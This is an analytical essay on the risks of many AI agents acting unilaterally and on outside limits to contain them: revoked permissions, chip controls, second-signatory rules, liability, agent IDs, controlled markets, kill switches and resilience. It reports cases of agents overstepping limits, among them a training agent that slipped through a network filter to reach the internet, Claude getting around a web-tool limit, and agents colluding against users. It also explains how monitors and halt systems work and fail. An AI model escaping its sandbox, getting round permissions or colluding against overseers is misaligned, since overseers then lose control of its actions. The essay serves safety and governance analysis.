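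All three companies ask a model to respect human oversight, but that is different from deferring to other agents that could take the same step. Suppose each agent needs its own user's approval, and agent and user each independently wrongly approve a harmful step 16% of the time. A single pair then takes the step 2.5% of the time. The chance that at least one pair takes it is 12% with five pairs and 92% with a hundred. Approval by separate users makes each agent safer, but any one pair can still act alone, just as any one country can under separate national laws. A boundary that the developer sets for every copy avoids this problem, though a mistake in the boundary also affects every copy.

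The rules must also change what models do. Anthropic found that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably improved its behaviour on tests that did not resemble them. Other training reduced misconduct on one kind of test without improving the results of separate audits. A model with such training looks safer than it is, so an assessor should test restraint in situations the developer did not train on.

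### When acting alone did good

History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. The principle also appears to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication Bostrom and colleagues call embarrassing.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember lone successes better than lone failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, if many people's separate pursuits of science amounted to one large bet that turned out well. Or past societies may have punished dissent so heavily that the curse usefully offset the pressure to conform. If that last explanation is right and the pressure is still strong, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. They think the pressure has weakened in science,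 which now awards prizes for being original and first.

Hornbein argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that the pressure to conform is still strong nearly everywhere. Loyalty, fear of punishment, the loss of funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further. Hornbein's examples of good unilateral action include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks that people already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

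The examples are weaker evidence about drastic steps than they seem. Tubman and Schindler opposed people who did not share their aims, whereas the curse concerns agents who want the same thing. Hospitals could have gone back to their old habits if handwashing had failed. Another of Hornbein's heroes, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and did good by not setting off a drastic step. Altruists are also not always a minor factor where weapons are concerned. The staff of *The Progressive* published how the hydrogen bomb works because they thought it would serve the public good.

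Hornbein is right about most everyday innovation, and a rule that made AI agents seek a majority before every unusual action would waste much of their value. But the pressures on Hornbein's list developed among people. An AI agent has no career or friendships at risk, so little may restrain it beyond its training and the limits others place on it. A commenter on the post suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Agents would form opinions independently, which makes their combined judgment more accurate, and use that judgment for important decisions.

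Whistleblowing is a harder case for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so an imagined vote among those able to leak would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate, including the American public, might have voted for it. Widening the electorate could therefore justify the leak, but it would also let a determined agent evade the principle, because the agent can usually imagine some group that would approve.

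Conformity can also strengthen groups that ought to break up. A criminal cartel is less stable if each boss leaves as soon as leaving seems best, and society benefits from that instability. The same would be true of AI agents colluding against their users. A rule that an agent must not act against its peers' wishes would then stop the one agent willing to report them from doing so. Agents should therefore not need the other agents' consent to tell a responsible person about a problem. Such a report is seldom a drastic step, since the person who receives it still decides what to do.

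In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in theory but doubts that it matters in most practical situations, because institutions already catch many errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect them. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

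The arithmetic supports Armstrong when later checks are good. If those checks stop 95% of harmful steps and let the good ones through, five agents acting on their own estimates would cause harm at V* = −1 about 3% of the time, about as often as they would with a majority vote. They would also miss almost no good steps.

Armstrong names three areas where such checks may be missing:

- Disasters that are very unlikely but extremely harmful. Laboratories that make flu viruses more dangerous have relied on reviews designed for ordinary research.
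- Activities that governments regulate poorly, as when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s.
- New technologies, which seldom have good rules in advance.

In 2016 Armstrong thought that future AI would belong to all three. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, since companies sometimes took months to notice what their agents had done. An assessor can apply the same distinction within one population of agents. Agents can act freely where a later check would catch a mistake, but they need strict rules of restraint for steps that take effect before anyone can review them.

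### Agents that ignore the rules

These rules bind only the agents that adopt them. With five agents and a step at V* = −1, a majority vote leads to harm 3% of the time. The chance rises to 17% if one agent ignores the result and follows its own estimate, and to about 30% if two do. The agents that keep to the vote can't make up for this, because they can't do more to show restraint than not act.

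An agent can fail to follow the rule without bad intentions. It may never have heard of the rule, may not think it is in a unilateral situation, or may underestimate how many others could act. Or it may follow the rule in tests, as its developer trained it to, but not in unfamiliar work. A reckless agent is worse. If one of the five will take the step regardless of the evidence or the vote, the chance of harm is 100%, however carefully the other four deliberate.

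## Limits imposed on agents from outside

Outside limits can restrain agents that won't restrain themselves. A reckless agent can ignore a vote, but it can't use a permission it doesn't have or a computer that someone has switched off. Some limits reduce the number of agents able to take a drastic step, or the chance that one takes it alone. Others help people stop the step sooner or reduce the damage it does.

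### Twenty agents under different limits

Suppose 20 agents each have an independent 1% chance a year of committing a catastrophic act.

| Limit | Calculation | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99^20 | 18.2% |
| Half as many agents | 1 − 0.99^10 | 9.6% |
| Any two agents must independently decide to act | 1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 | 1.7% |
| Others stop nine attempts in ten | 1 − 0.999^20 | 2.0% |

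Reducing the number of agents helps least here. Used alone, it would have to cut their number from twenty to two to match the effect of stopping nine in ten attempts.

Better defences might instead cut the damage from each act by 90%. The chance of at least one act would stay at 18.2%, but the average yearly loss would also fall by 90%, as it does when others stop nine attempts in ten.

### Fewer agents able to act

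The least disruptive way to reduce the number of agents that can do serious damage is to withdraw permissions. If only four of the twenty agents need to delete shared data, taking that permission from the other sixteen lowers the risk of a catastrophic deletion from 18.2% to 3.9%, and all twenty can go on working. This fails if an agent obtains another agent's password or finds a way around the limit, as Claude did with a web tool in 2026.

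In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the same idea globally. They want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors" by controlling advanced AI chips much as they control enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the correlation between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests is over 95%.

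Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient of each chip, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors would check data centres against these records, while satellites looked for undeclared sites. A chip can estimate its own position, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from the time signals take to travel between it and reference points at known locations. It could shut down if it left its permitted country or stopped receiving regular signed permission to keep running.

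Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it. They credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare. That record is only weak evidence about AI, because a thief can copy a model's weights in full, which is not possible with uranium.

They would therefore protect the weights as well, but only against terrorists and disloyal staff. Keeping out the most capable states could take years and would mean removing many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about public release, which nobody can reverse, and suggest an international ban on releasing models with the skill of an expert virologist.

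Chip controls also weaken as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, and the requirement halves every year. After ten years about ten chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to search offices and homes instead of data centres. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that don't depend on keeping such models scarce. If they are right, chip controls provide time to put other measures in place.

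Chip controls cannot keep powerful states from building advanced AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deter those states. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI must expect them to sabotage its project. The rivals could start with spying and hidden interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, because large data centres are hard to defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

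The main evidence is an analogy with nuclear deterrence, along with cases such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. But sabotage is itself a drastic step that any rival can take alone. If five rivals each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one attacks it is 23%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several precautions that address this danger. States would agree in advance on what each level of attack means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. An AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether the project complied, without revealing secrets.

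Deterrence also fails against a group that has no data centre to lose or whose project nobody has found. It might delay the most dangerous systems, but it does little to limit agents that are already running.

### A second key for irreversible actions

The United States applies a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. The rule protects against a rogue or mistaken officer, but it doesn't constrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

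Several proposals would give AI agents a similar second key. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that a person should check an agent's code, payments or messages before they affect real systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) describes an "oversight layer", which combines a monitor that flags actions with a way for the user, a manager or a trusted automated system to reject them. A company can install an oversight layer without waiting for others to do the same.

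The main drawback of requiring human approval is the time it takes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes a minute, a reviewer needs almost 17 hours to check one day's work. If only the 1% of actions that are hard to undo need approval, ten minutes is enough. This depends on classifying actions correctly, since an irreversible action mistaken for a routine one will go through without review.

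The risk also depends on who can serve as the second signatory. The 1.7% in the comparison applies when any two of the twenty agents can act together. If each agent could act only with one assigned partner, in ten fixed pairs, the risk would fall to 0.1%. An agent that can create extra identities can get around either rule by signing twice.

The second agent is useful only if it can disagree. Let r be the chance that it repeats the first agent's mistake when asked to approve an action. Across twenty agents, the risk is then

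1 − (1 − 0.01r)^20.

| Chance that the second agent repeats the mistake | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 78% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 18.2% |

In the last row, both agents always make the same error, so the rule does not reduce the risk. The 78% is the share of Claude Opus 5.5's errors that its other samples repeated in Beaumaster and Schrater's card-game test. Copies approving one another's decisions might therefore remove only about a fifth of the risk. A different model would be a better second signatory, and a person with separate information might be better still.

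Requiring a second signatory also blocks some good actions. If each signatory wrongly refuses a beneficial step 16% of the time, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve blocks it 29% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for permanently deleting records but too high for an emergency repair. An operator could let a single agent pause or isolate a system but require two to destroy anything.

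### Making developers and deployers pay

Liability gives companies a financial reason to make their agents safer. Suppose a company can cut the annual chance that its agents cause a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% by spending $30 million a year. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the precaution would save it an average of $500 million a year, far more than it costs.

But a company worth only $5 billion can't pay more than that, so the same precaution saves it only $25 million a year on average, which is less than the precaution costs. The incentive shrinks further if victims often can't prove whose agent caused the harm. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge careless companies more. However, no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

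Lawmakers must also decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. The company that deploys an agent chooses its tools and permissions, while the developer of the underlying model influences how the model behaves wherever it is used. According to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for developers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested placing some liability on the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over during an attack. Owners would then have a reason to secure their equipment in advance, which would limit the damage even if nobody identified the attacker.

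Compensation paid after a disaster comes too late to prevent it, but laws can require precautions beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that reaches its highest risk level is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind. A regulator that can fine a company for breaking its own policy can act before a catastrophe happens.

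### Knowing which agent did it

Interception is slow if nobody can tell whose agent is causing trouble. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to road safety. Training drivers helps, but roads also need traffic lights, and cars need number plates. They propose several equivalents for AI agents:

- Identity binding connects an agent, or what it does, to a person or company that can answer for it.
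- An agent ID distinguishes one running copy from another, and connects any helpers it creates to the original.
- A certificate states something about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it.
- A separate channel carries agents' traffic to a website, so the owner can close it without shutting out human visitors.

A Claude model filed 20 visa applications in 2026. If the first had carried an ID that led back to Anthropic, officials could have reported it to the company months before the other 19 arrived. Separate channels for agents would help most against an attack that spreads by itself, because websites could suspend all agent traffic while people worked out which agents were infected.

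Platforms are the most likely to introduce such measures, since they lose money when fake accounts multiply. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and creating accounts to stream it. An agent ID becomes more useful as more websites recognise it, so early adoption is the hardest part.

Certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from being certified. Thieves can also steal IDs or use them to find valuable targets.

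Another weakness is that IDs may not cover every agent. Suppose 16 of the 20 agents carry IDs, and others stop nine in ten attempts by those 16 but none by the other four. The yearly risk is then 5.5%, compared with 2.0% if all 20 carried IDs. Reckless owners are the least likely to register their agents, so the four without IDs would probably be riskier than average.

According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, agent infrastructure is less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. This leaves a gap, because even a perfect ID system only identifies the agent responsible for a harmful act and doesn't prevent it.

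### Controlled markets

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on groups of agents with different skills, which might together do what no single agent could do alone. Such a group could even amount to an AGI that nobody had deliberately built, and tests of the individual agents would miss it.

One proposal would let agents trade and cooperate inside a controlled market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' output before it took effect. Market rules would reward safe conduct. Monitoring, regulation and safety standards for each agent would provide three more layers of defence.

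The protection depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous acts, only one in 10,000 gets through. But if a single trick defeats all four layers 1% of the time, at least one in 100 gets through. Shared failures like this are likely when a developer uses the same model to run the agents, monitor them and check their certificates.

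The separation can't be complete either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that a fully sealed market would be useless, because the agents' work has to reach the real economy. But any opening allows a crisis inside to spread outside. Designers can make the openings narrow and slow, though this makes the agents less useful. A company might accept that for agents that handle large payments but not for those that write advertisements. Competitors outside the market would face no such restriction, so the arrangement probably needs regulation to last.

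### Stopping an agent in time

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that a developer can notice a problem and still be slow to stop the agent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

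In November OpenAI described a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, explained how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's number to Control Room.
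3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software checks whether it still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

OpenAI is working to remove the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns, so an agent gains nothing by attacking the switch. A fault in Control Room can also halt all of the company's frontier research, which is expensive but reversible.

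If the September agent had been spreading an attack that doubled every ten minutes, the attack would have grown about 75,000-fold in the roughly 162 minutes before staff stopped the agent. If output had ended 35 seconds after someone acknowledged the alert, the attack would have run for less than 16 minutes and grown only about threefold. Detecting the problem and responding to the alert account for nearly all of that shorter time, so noticing the problem sooner would help much more than removing the last 35 seconds.

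OpenAI has also tried to prevent a repeat of the escape. It now trains its models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has got online, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Such monitoring requires about 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A large company can afford that, but a smaller one may be tempted to skip it, and everyone's safety may then depend on the least careful developer.

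A halt system also works only on computers its owner controls. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while OpenAI's customer services rely on separate procedures. It cannot control stolen weights or another developer's agents. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers build these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. California's governor has ordered officials to develop a kill switch for leading models and to check regularly that it works. These checks are essential because OpenAI's automatic stop failed in the first publicly known case where it mattered.

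### Reducing the damage

Some defences work even when no one knows which agent will attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin called for "defensive acceleration" (d/acc), speeding up technologies that favour defence, particularly those that don't need a central authority to run them. Examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production to protect against disease, and software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws.

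Modest defences can have a large effect on anything that spreads. Suppose an engineered virus starts with 100 cases and each patient infects 1.8 others on average. By the tenth round of infection there are about 35,700 new cases. If air filters and masks halve transmission, each patient infects only 0.9 others, and the tenth round brings about 35. The defence works equally well whether the outbreak comes from a malicious agent, a mistaken one or nature, and regardless of how many agents could have released the virus.

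Kapoor and colleagues argue for a broad set of defences, of which making models behave well is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. The same limit could apply to resilience, since hospitals and town councils may be slow to install even good defences.

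Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues for the same priority on practical grounds, because competition will make it ever harder to prevent the release of dangerous systems, whereas resilience can build on existing methods for managing crises. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* names protective equipment, air cleaning and medical countermeasures as technologies for responding quickly to biological threats. The foundation also plans to help secure important organisations that can't afford strong computer defences. Securing them matters because an attacker looks for the weakest system whose compromise would still do enough harm.

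Timing is especially important in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI sells such tools, so it has an interest in this argument, but the advice to fix flaws early would be sound even if the window turned out to be long, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed.

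Resilience costs money even in years when nothing happens, so governments are tempted to put it off. It is also difficult to measure. Tests of a model before release don't predict well what will happen once people use it, so *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI. An assessor can at least time a practice recovery, for example by switching off a shared service and measuring how long its users take to restore it from backups.

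Resilience measures have limits. Air filters don't stop missiles, and backups can't replace people who have died. Where attackers keep a lasting advantage, resilience has to be combined with restrictions on who is able to attack.

### Does strong enforcement create a worse danger?

The main objection to these limits is that whoever enforces them becomes very powerful. An authority able to find and switch off every dangerous agent could also silence critics and disable its rivals' systems, so it would pose many of the same dangers as a single controller. Hendrycks and colleagues report that opponents of chip controls make a similar argument, claiming that the controls would concentrate power and make a world government possible.

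Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates how intrusive enforcement might have to be. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software screens the recordings and alerts officers when somebody appears to be preparing a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom offers this as a possible way to protect a world in which almost anyone could destroy a city, but acknowledges that it could also entrench a tyranny. It would also produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of eight billion people, officers would have to deal with 80 million innocent suspects.

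The objection to surveillance is strong when causing a catastrophe takes few resources, since enforcers would then have to watch nearly everyone. It is much weaker when causing one requires a large data centre. There are far fewer large data centres than people, they are visible to satellites, and inspecting them reveals little about anyone's private life. How much surveillance a society needs therefore depends on how much capability it takes to cause a catastrophe, and that amount may fall over time. Defences that reduce the damage can partly offset that fall, and most of them don't require watching anyone.

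Even mild tracking has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and suppress new ideas. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities of agents' owners and release them only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A website would then know that somebody was responsible for an agent without knowing who. The intermediary would still be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

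Who controls the off switch is equally important, and two bills in the US Congress differ on this. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but a senator blocked it in September 2026. A government could use its switch to stop a reckless company, but could also abuse it for political ends. Leaving the switch with companies avoids that problem but doesn't help if the company itself is taking the risk.

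Shared control is a third possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that several states would operate jointly. In a 2025 essay, Buterin proposed that industrial-scale AI chips should need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's systems while keeping their own running. Buterin would turn to this only if liability proved too weak.

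In Buterin's version, any one of the three bodies can stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing without good reason, the chance of an unnecessary halt is 27%. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, although a temporary halt does less harm than most drastic steps.

A majority rule avoids leaving the decision to one institution. Suppose five institutions share a switch, any three of them can use it, and each has a 10% chance of misusing its vote. The chance that three or more misuse their votes is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single enforcer. If each institution also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the chance that the switch fails is also 0.9%. Both figures assume the institutions fail independently. If all five rely on the same monitoring software, one error in it could mislead them all, and the risk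 would return to 10%.
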